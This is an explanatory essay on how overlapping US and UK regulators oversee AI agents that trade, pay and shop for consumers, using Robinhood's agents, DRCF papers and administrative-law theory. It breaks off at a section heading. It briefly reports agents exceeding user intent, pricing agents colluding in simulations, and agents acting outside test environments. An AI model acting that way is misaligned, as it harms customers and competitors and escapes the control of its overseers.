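# Overlapping regulators and the oversight of AI agents in markets

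## AI agents in markets and why several regulators share them

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out actions, such as trades or payments, with limited human supervision. During 2026 several brokers and crypto exchanges began offering agents to ordinary customers. The law that applies to these products is much older and splits markets among many authorities. In the United States one agency oversees securities, another oversees derivatives, several oversee banks, and others deal with deception and unfair competition. An agent that trades, pays and shops on a single instruction can fall under most of these agencies at once, and some of its actions may not be covered by any of them. Scholars of administrative law, the law that governs public agencies, had studied such divided authority long before trading agents went on sale.

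### What an agent is, and who stands behind it

DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a paper from a forum of four UK regulators, separates agents from assistants by what the system does with the information it finds. An assistant may fetch a live share price and report it, while an agent uses the price in a loop of planning and acting. The agent breaks a goal into subtasks, calls on other software, makes a payment, and may store a memory of the episode for next time. In the United States, Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, a bill introduced in 2026, has a similar definition. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the programs covered by the bill as ones that plan, act and use tools to complete a task, whereas a chatbot only responds to a prompt.

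*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) explains the legal difficulty by distinguishing two kinds of autonomy. The user keeps goal autonomy, the choice of what to achieve, while the agent has solution autonomy, the choice of how to achieve it. Solution autonomy weakens regulators' usual assumption that the people who run an activity can foresee and control its risks. Firms are already responsible for their employees' conduct, but Reed and colleagues think an agent can be treated like an employee only up to a point, because it does not reason as a person does and cannot give a reliable account of why it acted.

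Several parties are involved with any one agent. The developer is the company that builds the model or the agent. The deployer is the firm that offers the agent to customers or uses it in its own business. The user sets the goal. There may also be a recipient, who is affected by what the agent does but had no part in it. These terms can mislead anyone who reads across jurisdictions. Reed and colleagues warn that the EU's AI Act calls the developer a "provider" and the party they call the user a "deployer".

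The roles matter because each party knows different things. Developers know how their models tend to fail but not what people will do with them. Deployers adapt the model to the setting where harm happens, and they are often smaller and less technically capable than the developer. Users know their own purposes but little about the model. A regulator that can reach only one of these parties will lack information the others hold.

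### What agents were doing in 2026

The US broker Robinhood is the clearest case because it launched trading and shopping by agents together. On May 27, Robinhood (2026) announced that customers could connect their own agents to its platform. The trading agent works from a dedicated account and can spend only the money in it. Trading began with shares, and the company said options, crypto, futures and event contracts (contracts that pay out if a stated event happens) would follow. The shopping agent gets a virtual credit card with a spending limit. A customer can tell it, for example, to buy sneakers when the price drops below $300, and can choose whether to approve each purchase.

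In September Robinhood built agents into its app, so customers no longer had to connect anything. In *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, Roberts (2026) describes watching a demonstration in which the user picked an OpenAI or Anthropic model and told it in plain English what to do, such as buy $200 of Ford stock. The customer must approve each trade by default but can turn that setting off. Robinhood (2026) reported that by then more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents, and that agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day. Roberts calls these 30 million uses transactions, but an agent can use a tool without making a trade.

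Competitors introduced agent products at about the same time. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) lists one from the broker Public in March, one from the crypto exchange Coinbase in June, and one from SoFi later that month.

The small print under the May announcement illustrates the regulatory problem, because several companies provide the services that the customer sees in one app. Robinhood Financial, a registered broker-dealer, takes the orders, and Robinhood Securities clears them. Robinhood Credit offers the card and describes itself as a technology company, not a bank. Coastal Community Bank issues the card under license from Visa. Robinhood Money, a licensed money transmitter, runs the spending account.

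Robinhood says it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents that customers connect. Roberts reports that the company does not consider hosting the built-in agents to be financial advice, and that it compares acting on their suggestions to asking the internet or a friend. He calls liability unclear. The company's argument fits the May product better than the September one, where Robinhood is a deployer in the ordinary sense because it chooses which models to offer and presents them to customers.

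Seven Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee had already objected to the May version. On June 23 they sent 13 questions to the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to Finder, they argued that the "third-party tool" label could let platforms avoid investor protections. They also asked whether AI developers could be held accountable. The SEC oversees share trading but not credit cards, and the same launch included both.

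### How regulators get their mandates

A regulator's mandate is the set of tasks and powers that statute gives it, and it has no others. Its perimeter is the legal boundary around the firms and activities it may supervise. A firm inside the perimeter usually has to get a license, keep records and accept inspections. A firm just outside may have no obligations to that regulator, even if it does something very similar.

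Legislatures usually define a regulator's mandate by type of firm, product, activity or kind of harm. US banking law divides banks among several federal agencies by type of institution. US law also divides regulation by product. The SEC regulates securities and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures, even when the same person buys both for the same reason. The EU's MiFID II directive regulates an activity, algorithmic trading. As *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (2026) summarizes the directive, firms that engage in this trading must maintain risk controls, keep detailed records and notify regulators of what they do. Mandates based on harm apply across industries. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office protects people's information rights, and its Competition and Markets Authority deals with harm to competition and to consumers. Mandates often mix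 these approaches. The SEC's authority, for example, starts from a product but also covers the firms that broker it.

These lines worked fairly well when each firm did one recognizable thing, but a single AI agent can cross several of them. Suppose a US consumer has an agent that trades shares and event contracts, moves cash between banks and buys goods. The consumer tells it to buy a washing machine once the price falls below $600, and to pay for it by selling whichever holding looks weakest. The agent closes an event contract and sells some shares, which have different regulators. It then moves the proceeds from one bank to another, which brings in some mandates based on the type of firm and others based on the activity of transmitting money. When it chooses a retailer, a consumer protection agency is responsible for dealing with any misleading offer. Throughout, the agent reads the consumer's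 financial history, which raises privacy questions.

Before agents, customers connected these steps themselves, and each firm answered for its own step. Now software connects them, and problems can arise where one step leads to the next. The Regulatory Review gives the example of a developer that configures a shopping agent, out of the user's sight, to favor retailers that share revenue with it. If that agent were buying the washing machine, the conflict of interest would start in the shopping, but part of the loss might show up in the brokerage account, as shares sold too early to pay for a purchase the customer did not need to make. Neither a securities regulator looking at the sale nor a consumer agency looking at the purchase would see anything unusual.

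The problem also arises outside the United States. According to the DRCF, a single retail assistant could raise questions of data protection, network security, financial regulation, online safety, competition and consumer law at the same time. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) similarly concludes that no single body of rules covers agents that pay in stablecoins (crypto tokens pegged to a currency) and rely on other companies' models and cloud services.

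The four UK regulators agree that existing duties still apply and that a firm stays responsible for compliance when its agent acts autonomously. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* notes, however, that financial rules refer to "persons" or "firms" making decisions, and that it is unclear how they apply to a choice no person approved. A firm may well be responsible even when nobody is sure what a particular rule required of it.

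### Four kinds of shared authority

Regulators overlap when two or more of them have authority over the same conduct or firm. In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, a much-cited study of American agencies, Freeman and Rossi (2012) distinguish four arrangements that cause different kinds of trouble. They think these differences are hidden by the common term "redundancy", which suggests that one of the regulators is unnecessary.

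In the simplest case, the legislature gives essentially the same function to two agencies. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) both enforce US antitrust law. The duplication is not complete, since the department can bring criminal cases and the FTC tends to seek orders about future conduct. If pricing agents from rival shops learned to keep prices high together, either agency might have reason to investigate, and the two would have to decide which one would proceed. They have disagreed over enforcement policy before.

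Related assignments are more common in finance. Each agency has its own sector or product within a larger scheme, as the SEC has securities and the CFTC has futures. In principle the two could work separately, but some products fit both categories. Both commissions have claimed authority over security futures, which are futures contracts on securities. An agent that holds shares and event contracts in one strategy makes the boundary similarly hard to maintain, because it may sell one for reasons that concern only the other.

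Agencies with different primary missions sometimes have to work together on particular tasks, which Freeman and Rossi call interacting assignments. Their example is the US border, where land managers, wildlife officials and border police all work on the same land. *Administrative Law Goes to Wall Street* (Gersen, 2014) gives a market example from the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 overhaul of US financial regulation. The Act created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) to protect customers, and requires it to consult the regulators responsible for the soundness of banks before proposing a rule. A CFPB rule on payments by AI agents would have to go through that consultation, with the bureau considering customers who lose money and the bank regulators considering the banks that have to refund them.

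The last arrangement requires concurrence, meaning that every agency must agree before anything happens, so each one holds a veto. Freeman and Rossi's example is a power line across federal land, which may need approval from numerous agencies. Dodd-Frank created a similar but much weaker veto in financial regulation. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, made up mostly of the heads of financial regulators, can set aside a CFPB rule by a two-thirds vote if the rule would endanger the banking system or financial stability. The council can act only after the CFPB has finished the rule, and no single member can block it alone.

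It is safer to classify tasks than agencies, because the same two agencies can fall into more than one of these categories. The SEC and the CFTC have related assignments, but Gersen points out that parts of Dodd-Frank let either commission enforce the other's rules, and for that task they share a single function.

### Overlap and underlap

Freeman and Rossi's categories describe authority that somebody holds. The opposite is a gap, where no regulator has clear authority over harmful conduct. Some scholars call this underlap, after the title of Gersen's 2006 article on overlapping and underlapping jurisdiction. Gersen imagines a legislature dividing a policy field between two agencies. The legislature decides whether to give each part of the field to only one agency or let them share, and separately whether to assign the whole field or leave some of it out.

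| | Each part goes to one agency | Agencies share some parts |
|---|---|---|
| **Whole field assigned** | No overlap, no gap | Overlap, no gap |
| **Part of the field left out** | Gap, no overlap | Overlap and gap together |

The bottom right-hand corner of Gersen's scheme, where regulators overlap but still leave part of the activity unassigned, is the one to worry about with agents. Three agencies can have authority over a payment while no agency has clear authority over the instruction that led to it. Gersen adds that the edges of the unassigned part are usually ambiguous, so regulators may disagree in good faith about whether a gap exists.

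Some omissions in the rules are not gaps in this sense. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) points to the model risk guidance that US bank regulators revised in April 2026, which explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves them to each bank's general risk management. This is a serious omission for a bank trying to work out what its supervisors expect. But the regulators can still examine the bank and its agents. They could also write a specific standard without new power from Congress, whereas closing a true gap usually requires a statute.

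### Why legislatures divide authority

Freeman and Rossi collect several explanations for why Congress divides authority among agencies even though the arrangement is awkward. Lawmakers may have good reasons, such as wanting the expertise of more than one agency or hoping that an industry will find two regulators harder to capture than one. Other explanations have more to do with how Congress works.

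One reason authority is divided is the congressional committee system. Members gain influence from the agencies their committees oversee, so when new authority is available, each committee tries to win a share for its own agencies. In 2009 the chair of the House Agriculture Committee insisted that a climate bill let the Department of Agriculture, not the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), certify farmers' emissions offsets. Divided authority also lets members claim credit for what goes well and blame the agency they do not oversee for the rest. Financial regulation has a well-known split of this kind. The House Financial Services Committee, whose members wrote to the SEC about Robinhood, oversees securities, while the agriculture committees oversee the CFTC because futures trading developed around grain.

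Compromise is another reason regulators share authority. Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast modeled it in 1989, and Freeman and Rossi apply their model to vehicle emissions. Each possible policy is a point on a map, with stricter environmental protection along one axis and more shelter for established carmakers along the other. The House, the Senate and the President each have a favorite point and will accept any policy closer to it than the present one. The policies all three would accept form their zone of agreement.

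The model then adds two existing agencies, each with a preferred policy. The EPA leans toward strict protection, and the highway safety agency is more sympathetic to the carmakers. Either agency alone would choose a policy outside the zone, so the lawmakers cannot agree to put either one in charge. If they put both in charge, the agencies have to compromise, and some of the possible compromises lie inside the zone. Dividing the authority can therefore get the lawmakers roughly the bargain they would have struck themselves, without the expense of a new agency. Freeman and Rossi caution that the model shows why lawmakers might find division attractive beforehand, but does not guarantee that the agencies will produce the policy the lawmakers hoped for.

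Sometimes nobody intended the overlap. Congress adds powers to old statutes over decades, and the combined result may be one that no majority would vote for. Courts can also create overlap. When the Supreme Court held in 2007 that the Clean Air Act covers greenhouse gases, it created a potential overlap between the EPA's authority over emissions and the highway safety agency's authority over fuel economy. Marisam (2011), in *Duplicative Delegations*, argues that most grants of the same authority to different agencies are either unintentional or a side effect of some other aim. Gersen, by contrast, describes Dodd-Frank as a web of shared authority that Congress mostly built on purpose. The two accounts are compatible, since Marisam describes federal law in general and Gersen a single statute, but together they suggest that overlaps don't all have the same origin.

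Freeman and Rossi expect Congress to resist coordination that undoes a division its members wanted, and to be more welcoming where the division was an accident. The oversight of AI agents involves both kinds of division. Nobody who voted for the securities, banking or consumer statutes was deciding who should oversee software that does all three jobs, so the combined overlap looks accidental. But congressional committees on both sides of the boundary between securities and futures have reasons to keep it. Regulators will probably find it easier to agree on how to handle agents that cross that boundary than to persuade Congress to move it.

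## Listing the regulators that a given AI agent falls under

Regulators get their authority over an AI agent from statutes, and a statute applies when certain facts are present. A trigger is a fact that gives a regulator authority. Selling insurance, for example, is a trigger for an insurance regulator, whatever the seller calls the product. A list of regulators therefore has to start from what the agent does, rather than from a label such as "trading app" or "shopping assistant", and making one takes four steps.

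1. Break the agent's task into actions. An action is anything that affects money, property, data or another person, such as reading an account balance, ranking products, placing an order or accepting a contract.
2. Name the firm legally responsible for each action. It may be the deployer, the developer or a licensed partner that carries out that step.
3. Match each action to a trigger in a statute, and write down the facts that the trigger depends on.
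4. Record what each regulator can do about the action: demand records, set rules or punish.

The deployer's engineers can give a better list of the agent's actions than its users can. The engineers decide which outside software the agent may call, and each permission allows at least one action. Users are a poor source because an agent can combine steps that used to be separate, which DRCF calls bundling. A shopping agent might pull personal data from several places, compare products, accept terms, start a payment and pass data to the companies that deliver the goods, while the user notices only one event.

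Naming the responsible firm is harder when several companies contribute to one action. The UK regulators describe a "many hands problem", in which accountability is scattered among the company that provides the model, the one that builds it into a system and the one that deploys it. A first list need only name the firm that a regulator would write to first and note any other firm that plausibly shares responsibility. Contracts between the firms may decide who pays, but they do not bind the regulator.

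Whether a statute applies to an agent often depends on something that has little to do with technology. Some statutes apply only to firms that charge for a service, some only to banks, and some only to people who act on purpose. *A view from DC*, an opinion column by Zweifel-Keegan for the privacy association IAPP, describes Senate testimony by the law professor Paul Ohm, who argued that hacking laws extend poorly to agents because the main federal statute requires a person to "intentionally access" a computer. If an agent breaks into a system that nobody told it to enter, there may be no person who intended the access.

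The list needs a separate entry for each regulator's powers, because a regulator may have authority over some conduct but lack some powers over it. The FTC can sue a company that deceives its customers, but it does not send examiners on routine visits as bank regulators do. It will usually learn about a faulty agent from complaints or the press, whereas a bank examiner might find the fault before anyone complains.

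### The UK retail assistant

In its March 2026 paper, the DRCF applied this kind of analysis to an imaginary assistant that a large UK retailer uses to deal with customers. The assistant recommends products and substitutes, answers complaints, books deliveries, arranges returns, starts refunds and applies loyalty discounts. It can read customers' purchase histories and place or change orders within spending limits the retailer sets. It also exchanges information with payment processors, credit reference agencies, insurers and couriers, and is connected to other agents that adjust prices and coordinate supplies.

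The retailer is the responsible firm for nearly all of this, so the main task is to match each action to the regulator it triggers. For the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the trigger is a decision made solely by automated means that has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. Such a decision requires meaningful human involvement. The paper's examples are offering credit and applying loyalty discounts. Refusing credit fairly clearly has such an effect, but an ordinary discount voucher may not, and the regulators say the answer depends on context. The ICO would also check whether the retailer tells customers how it uses their data.

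The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) is relevant if the assistant recommends store credit or insurance. Depending on what the assistant does, the retailer might need FCA authorization to give financial advice or arrange deals. The retailer could then fall under the Consumer Duty, FCA rules that require firms to deliver good outcomes for customers and avoid foreseeable harm. The FCA has no separate requirements for AI agents, so it would have no reason to act on an assistant that sells only groceries and furniture.

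An AI agent can fall under the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) on consumer or competition grounds. The consumer grounds include affecting whether a customer gets a refund, unfair cancellation terms, and steering customers away from rivals' offers. The competition grounds include collusion and exchanging sensitive commercial information with competitors. Collusion is unlikely to happen through the assistant that talks to customers. It is more likely to happen through the pricing agents connected to it, which someone who listed only the assistant's own actions would miss. In simulations, agents built on language models have settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to, though the regulators note that these findings come from controlled settings rather than real markets.

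It is doubtful whether Ofcom, the communications regulator, belongs on the list. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom regulates services that search more than one website or database, which must assess and reduce the risk that users will come across illegal content or content harmful to children. The paper's example is an assistant that looks at other retailers' sites to compare prices. But the regulators had already stipulated that the assistant does not search or compare across other retailers' sites, so the example does not apply on the facts given. The assistant does consult several of the retailer's own databases, which complicates the question. According to a footnote in the paper, whether an agent's search tool falls under the Act depends on the facts and cannot be assumed. Ofcom is therefore best listed as "not on present facts", with a note that the answer would change if the assistant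 searched other retailers' sites.

Later in the year the same regulators turned to personal AI agents, which act for the customer rather than the shop. DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement of October 30, explains how existing law applies to these agents. On November 16, the four regulators published a letter to ministers setting out what they expect of firms that bring such agents to market (DRCF, 2026).

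Personal agents make it much harder to identify the responsible firm. A retailer is responsible when its own assistant wrongly refuses a refund, but if a customer's agent buys the wrong thing from that retailer, the company behind the agent may have no contract with the retailer and no financial license. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. This suggests the FCA expects some of these products to come from companies it does not normally supervise.

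### The example agent in the United States

This example uses the invented agent that trades, banks and shops for a US consumer. Its deployer, a software company with no financial license, charges a flat monthly fee and runs the agent on another company's model. A registered broker executes the share trades, and a registered futures firm handles the event contracts. Two banks hold the customer's cash, and one of them issues the card that the agent shops with. The customer can choose to approve each action or let the agent act without approval.

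Two of the regulators in the table are private bodies. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) regulates brokers under the SEC's oversight, and the National Futures Association (NFA) regulates futures firms under the CFTC's.

| Regulator | What the agent does | Trigger | Firms within reach | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SEC** | Chooses, buys and sells shares | Acting as a broker in securities, or advising on them for pay | The broker; the deployer, if it meets either definition; anyone, for fraud | Inspects registered firms, writes rules, brings civil cases |
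| **FINRA** | Buys and sells shares | Membership, which brokers need in order to deal with the public | The broker | Inspects members, writes rules for SEC approval, fines and expels members |
| **CFTC** | Chooses, buys and sells event contracts | Handling derivatives orders for customers, or advising on derivatives for pay | The exchange and the futures firm; the deployer, if it meets a definition; anyone, for fraud or manipulation | Inspects registered firms, writes rules, brings civil cases |
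| **NFA** | Buys and sells event contracts | Membership, which most firms that handle customers' derivatives need | The futures firm; the deployer, if it has to join | Audits members, writes rules under CFTC oversight, fines and expels members |
| **Federal bank regulators** | Moves cash, pays by card | Being a bank, or performing certain services for one | Both banks; the deployer, if it works for a bank | Inspect, write rules, issue orders and penalties |
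| **CFPB** | Moves cash, pays by card | Offering consumers a financial product or service, such as payments | The banks; the deployer, if it is providing such a service | Writes rules and brings cases; inspects only large banks and certain other firms |
| **FTC** | Chooses retailers, buys goods | Unfair or deceptive practices, or unfair competition | The deployer, the developer and the retailer, but not banks | Demands documents and brings cases; limited power to fine for a first offense |
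| **States** | All of the above | Money transmission, consumer protection, privacy and gambling laws, among others | Most firms that serve the state's residents | Vary by state and statute |

The table has no row for data protection because the United States has no general federal regulator like the ICO. The FTC and the states handle much of data protection, and the financial regulators apply privacy rules to the firms they supervise. An EU version would need more rows because the AI Act gives powers to its own authorities.

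In the washing machine example, the customer wanted the agent to pay for the machine by selling the weakest holding. Closing the event contract, selling the shares and moving the proceeds already involve seven of the eight rows in the table, before the agent has chosen a retailer. Most of that authority is over the broker, the futures firm and the banks, but the customer deals mainly with the deployer. Except in cases of fraud or manipulation, only the FTC and the states clearly have authority over the deployer, and all the other entries for it are conditional.

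### Where the triggers are in dispute

The most important condition is whether the deployer gives investment advice. Under the Investment Advisers Act, an adviser is someone in the business of advising others about securities for compensation. The deployer charges a fee, and an agent told to sell the weakest holding has to form some judgment about the customer's shares, which looks a good deal like advice. The deployer would answer that it sells general-purpose software, that the customer sets the goal, and that nobody at the company has an opinion about any share.

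Robinhood made a bolder argument about its built-in agents, comparing acting on their suggestions to asking the internet or a friend. The comparison would not help the deployer much, because the customer pays a monthly fee and the agent uses information about what the customer owns. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court held that the publisher of an impersonal investment newsletter was not an adviser under the Act, but an agent that works from one customer's account is hard to call impersonal.

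Robinhood also has a defense that the deployer lacks, because it is a broker. The Act exempts brokers whose advice is solely incidental to their brokerage and who receive no special compensation for it. A broker that relies on this exemption must still act in a retail customer's best interest whenever it recommends a trade. The SEC said in 2019 that a broker with unlimited discretion over an account falls outside the exemption. If a customer turns approval off, the agent chooses and executes trades by itself. The SEC did not have to consider in 2019 whether the broker then has discretion or only the software does.

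A separate dispute is whether the deployer is also a broker, alongside the registered one. The Securities Exchange Act defines a broker as someone in the business of effecting securities transactions for others. Courts and the SEC look at several facts, including whether a company earns a fee on each trade, solicits orders or holds customers' money. The deployer can argue that it isn't a broker because it charges a flat fee and leaves the money with others. If it began taking a small cut of each trade, that argument would be considerably weaker, even if the agent behaved the same way.

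Both disputes arise again with event contracts, since the Commodity Exchange Act has its own definitions of firms that handle orders and firms that advise for pay. The contracts also raise a third dispute, over who regulates them. An event contract on one company's results may count as a kind of swap that the SEC regulates, and several states have argued in court that contracts on sports are gambling under state law. The SEC and the CFTC agreed in 2026 on how to work together, but their agreement cannot change statutory definitions.

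The CFPB clearly has authority over the banks that handle payments, but it is less clear what its rules require when an AI agent makes the payment. Federal law limits a consumer's losses from unauthorized electronic transfers. It generally does not protect consumers who gave another person access to their account, until they tell the bank to stop honoring that person's transfers. Suppose a customer gives an agent access and it buys two washing machines instead of one. The bank will say that the customer authorized the agent, while the customer will say that nobody authorized the second machine and may add that software is not a "person".

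Anyone making the list should leave these entries marked as disputed and note beside each one the fact that would settle it and the regulator that could answer. A deployer can also ask the regulator's staff for a no-action letter, in which they state that they would not recommend enforcement on the facts described. But the request draws attention to the product, and the answer may be unwelcome.

### Where the US market regulators stand

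Orrick's *CFTC chair announces formation of Innovation Task Force* (2026) reports that CFTC chair Michael Selig launched the task force on March 24 to help develop a regulatory framework for AI and autonomous systems, for crypto assets, and for prediction markets, where people trade event contracts. An AI agent that trades event contracts for a customer thus falls into two of these three areas. According to Markets Media's *CFTC Chairman Selig Forms Innovation Task Force*, a reprint of the official release, Selig's adviser Michael Passalacqua leads the task force, and its duties include coordinating with the SEC.

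In September the CFTC announced a series of public roundtables, the first of them on "artificial intelligence and agentic finance", held on October 28. EconoTimes' *CFTC to Examine Super Intelligence Trading Agents at Oct. 28 Forum* (2026) describes the first of the two sessions on the agenda as a discussion of how very advanced systems could change trading, price formation, risk management and oversight in derivatives markets. The second dealt with agents that carry out transactions for market participants. Panelists were to discuss what part such agents play in a trade and which CFTC rules cover a transaction that software makes for someone else.

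That second session covered the middle two steps of the procedure, naming the responsible firm and finding the trigger. Both were on the agenda as questions, and the agenda included no decision. The speakers EconoTimes lists came mostly from technology and trading companies, along with a fund industry association. The list includes no consumer group or other regulator, although the agents on sale in 2026 were aimed at ordinary customers and did things that other agencies regulate.

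Selig's speech also left these questions open. Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance* reports that he promised a "grounded" approach that would take account of the risks, and asked for the industry's views. EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026) reports that he asked how the rules apply to software that trades crypto for its users and who is accountable for what it does. The example was a refrigerator that stakes Ether, which means it locks up crypto tokens to help run a blockchain and earns a reward. The example is fanciful but useful for testing a list of regulators, because the refrigerator's maker, the software developer, the crypto platform and the owner could each say that another was accountable, and someone listing the regulators of a home appliance would be unlikely to include a derivatives regulator.

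House Democrats, including Representatives Bill Foster and Brad Sherman, wrote to the SEC's chair in June about Robinhood. Their objection to the "third-party tool" label concerns who gives the advice and who is the broker. They also asked about AI developers, which raises the issue of how far responsibility extends beyond the firms the SEC already licenses. In 2023, the SEC proposed that brokers and advisers eliminate or neutralize certain conflicts of interest in the predictive software they use with investors. The rule could have covered an agent that steers customers toward trades that pay the firm, but the SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025. The answers to the letter therefore depend mainly on the older definitions of broker and adviser and the duties attached to them.

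FINRA has given brokers more practical advice. Its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, warns that agents may act without human approval, exceed what the user intended, and take a series of steps that is hard to trace afterward. FINRA suggests that firms consider how to monitor what an agent can access, which actions should need a person's approval, and how to track the agent's decisions. It has also told members that its rules apply whatever technology they use.

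This advice is about agents that brokers themselves use, so it fits the agents Robinhood built into its app in September better than the outside agents customers could connect from May. FINRA could still examine how a broker handles orders from an outside agent, because the broker is a member. But it has no authority over the company that built the agent unless that company is also a member.

### How a list goes wrong

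Companies can keep regulators off the list by calling an agent a tool. The word suggests that the customer acts and the software only helps, so nobody is giving advice and the provider just supplies a connection. The lowest level on DRCF's scale of autonomy is a "tool", which does only what the user asks in the moment and takes no outside action. An "assistant" proposes steps and leaves the user to carry them out, while an "operator" completes a limited task once the user has authorized it. The example agent is close to an assistant when approval is on and becomes an operator when approval is off. It is not a tool in DRCF's sense at either setting. Because the customer controls the setting, whoever makes the list should assume the most autonomous one the product allows.

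FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has used the word "tool" to reach the opposite conclusion. At a Reuters event on September 25, 2026, he criticized companies for describing agents as if they were people, which he called an attempt to avoid liability for results the companies had caused. Zweifel-Keegan quotes him as saying that when someone tells a tool to do something and it obeys, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" On this view, the responsibility lies with whoever gave the instruction. This argument works well against a company that uses an agent in its own business. It is less decisive for a consumer product, because the customer also gives instructions, and a deployer could cite the same remark in its defense.

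In 2024 Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, dissented when the agency penalized Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool that could produce fake reviews, arguing that a developer should not be liable because others could misuse a general-purpose product. Under Ferguson's leadership, the FTC later canceled the order. The dissent and the cancellation suggest that the agency will be slow to pursue a developer for what customers might do, and quicker to act when a company's own agent has caused harm. In September 2026 the FTC opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. The investigation reportedly covers safety controls, the handling of consumer data and agents that acted outside their test environments. The FTC's row should therefore include developers as well as deployers, even if deployers come first.

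In the DRCF's *Maximising Consumer Interests in AI*, an account of a discussion in the UK Parliament, Karen Croxson of the CMA says that businesses remain responsible for what their AI agents say and do. Listing an agent's regulators is harder when it is unclear whose agent it is. A retailer's assistant plainly belongs to the retailer, but an agent that a customer picks from a menu in a broker's app could belong, in different respects, to the broker, the developer or the customer.

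Lists also go out of date as agents change. Robinhood's trading agents handled only shares at first, so a list made at launch would have had the SEC and FINRA in its trading rows. Adding futures or event contracts brings in the CFTC, the NFA and a different set of registered firms. When Robinhood put agents inside its own app in September, the agents' actions hardly changed, but there was a stronger case for treating Robinhood as the responsible firm. The UK retailer could bring in Ofcom with a small change, such as letting its assistant check other shops when an item is out of stock.

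An agent can gain new actions without a product launch. DRCF notes that common technical standards, such as the Model Context Protocol, have made it much easier to connect agents to outside software. If customers can add connections themselves, an agent may gain an action that nobody at the deployer has reviewed. A new source of revenue can matter as much as a new connection, as the fee on each trade showed. The deployer should therefore repeat the four steps whenever the agent gains a permission, a partner or a source of revenue, or when a default setting changes. Some of the new actions will match no trigger and need separate treatment.

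Regulators and deployers can check the list against records of what the agent did. Ferguson said that "audit trails tell the real story", and Zweifel-Keegan infers that companies will need tamper-proof logs showing who authorized each task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied. The FTC has not made that a rule, and one remark at a conference is thin support for calling it a federal standard, as the column does. The logs would still be worth keeping, because a deployer that compares a month of them with its list will find the actions missing from the list, and a regulator can ask for the same comparison.

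## Finding conduct that no regulator covers

After a deployer matches its agent's actions to triggers, some actions may match none, and others may match a trigger that gives no regulator the power to prevent the harm. Having many regulators gives little assurance that one will handle the problem, because each can reasonably assume that another is doing so.

### Why nobody goes first

William Buzbee, a law professor, explained in *The Regulatory Commons* (2003) how a widely recognized harm can go unregulated even when many authorities could act on it. The name comes from the tragedy of the commons, in which herders ruin a shared pasture because each gains from adding one more animal. In Buzbee's version, the shared resource is the opportunity to regulate, and the authorities neglect it.

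The argument starts with a harm whose causes and effects do not fit within any one regulator's jurisdiction. Several regulators could deal with part of it, but none has the lead, so people who want action do not know where to ask. Suppose 900 customers lose money because their AI agents sold shares too early when raising cash for purchases. A single office would find 900 complaints hard to ignore, but if they are split among the SEC, FINRA, the CFPB, the FTC and dozens of states, each office may see only what look like a few minor complaints about a new product.

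A regulator that notices the pattern anyway has little to gain by acting. It would spend staff time on a problem it can only partly solve, and other regulators could later make its rule ineffective. It may have to share the credit if the rule works, and critics are unlikely to single it out if it does nothing. Legislators have similar incentives, and Buzbee argues that the general preference for the status quo is especially strong when both the harm and the oversight are dispersed. After years of neglect, a crisis may lead to sudden, strict regulation.

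An authority that does act first can also lose in court. *A Biotechnology “Regulatory Commons” Problem* (2021) applies the theory to three Hawaii counties that passed ordinances on genetically engineered crops. Federal and state regulation of the crops had significant gaps, but federal courts struck down the ordinances, holding that state law already occupied the field.

An order from Congress does not guarantee quick action either. Weaver (2014) cites press accounts that described the Volcker rule, which limits banks' trading for their own profit, as stuck among the five agencies that had to write it. The agencies finished in December 2013, more than three years after Congress ordered the rule.

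Overlap can sometimes help close gaps. Todd Aagaard found that sharing authority let the EPA and the federal workplace safety agency bridge gaps between their statutes. But two agencies can learn the limits of each other's mandates fairly well, which is harder for the many regulators of an AI agent that trades, banks and shops. Regulators that clearly have authority may also wait for one another to act, but that is underenforcement rather than a gap in coverage.

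### How statutes and courts leave gaps

Buzbee's theory explains why gaps stay open, and Gersen's work on underlap deals with how they arise, often at the edge of a statutory definition. Legislators define a regulated business with the products of their day in mind, then add exceptions for companies that do a little of the same thing on the side. A general-purpose agent does a little of many things, so its deployer may have an argument for an exception under several statutes at once.

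Courts can leave gaps because a judge decides whether the agency in the case has the power it claims. If it does not, the judge has no duty to find another agency that does. Gersen's article followed *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006), in which the Supreme Court held that the attorney general could not use federal drug law to stop doctors from prescribing lethal drugs where state law allowed it. The Court did not have to decide whether some other federal official could. States still regulated the doctors in that case, but sometimes no other regulator has clear authority. In 2000 the Court held that the Food and Drug Administration had no authority over tobacco, and no federal agency had clear authority over what went into cigarettes until Congress passed a statute in 2009.

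A more recent case concerned Tornado Cash, self-running software that hides the origin of crypto payments. *The AI Agent Revolution in Crypto* (Fodouop and Ndiaye, 2025) reports that a federal appeals court barred the Treasury from using its sanctions power to blacklist the service's unchangeable code, because the code was not anyone's property. An agency that stretches an old definition to cover AI agents also risks losing in court. Federal judges have no longer had to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute since the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright* in 2024.

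### Deposits that move without the bank knowing

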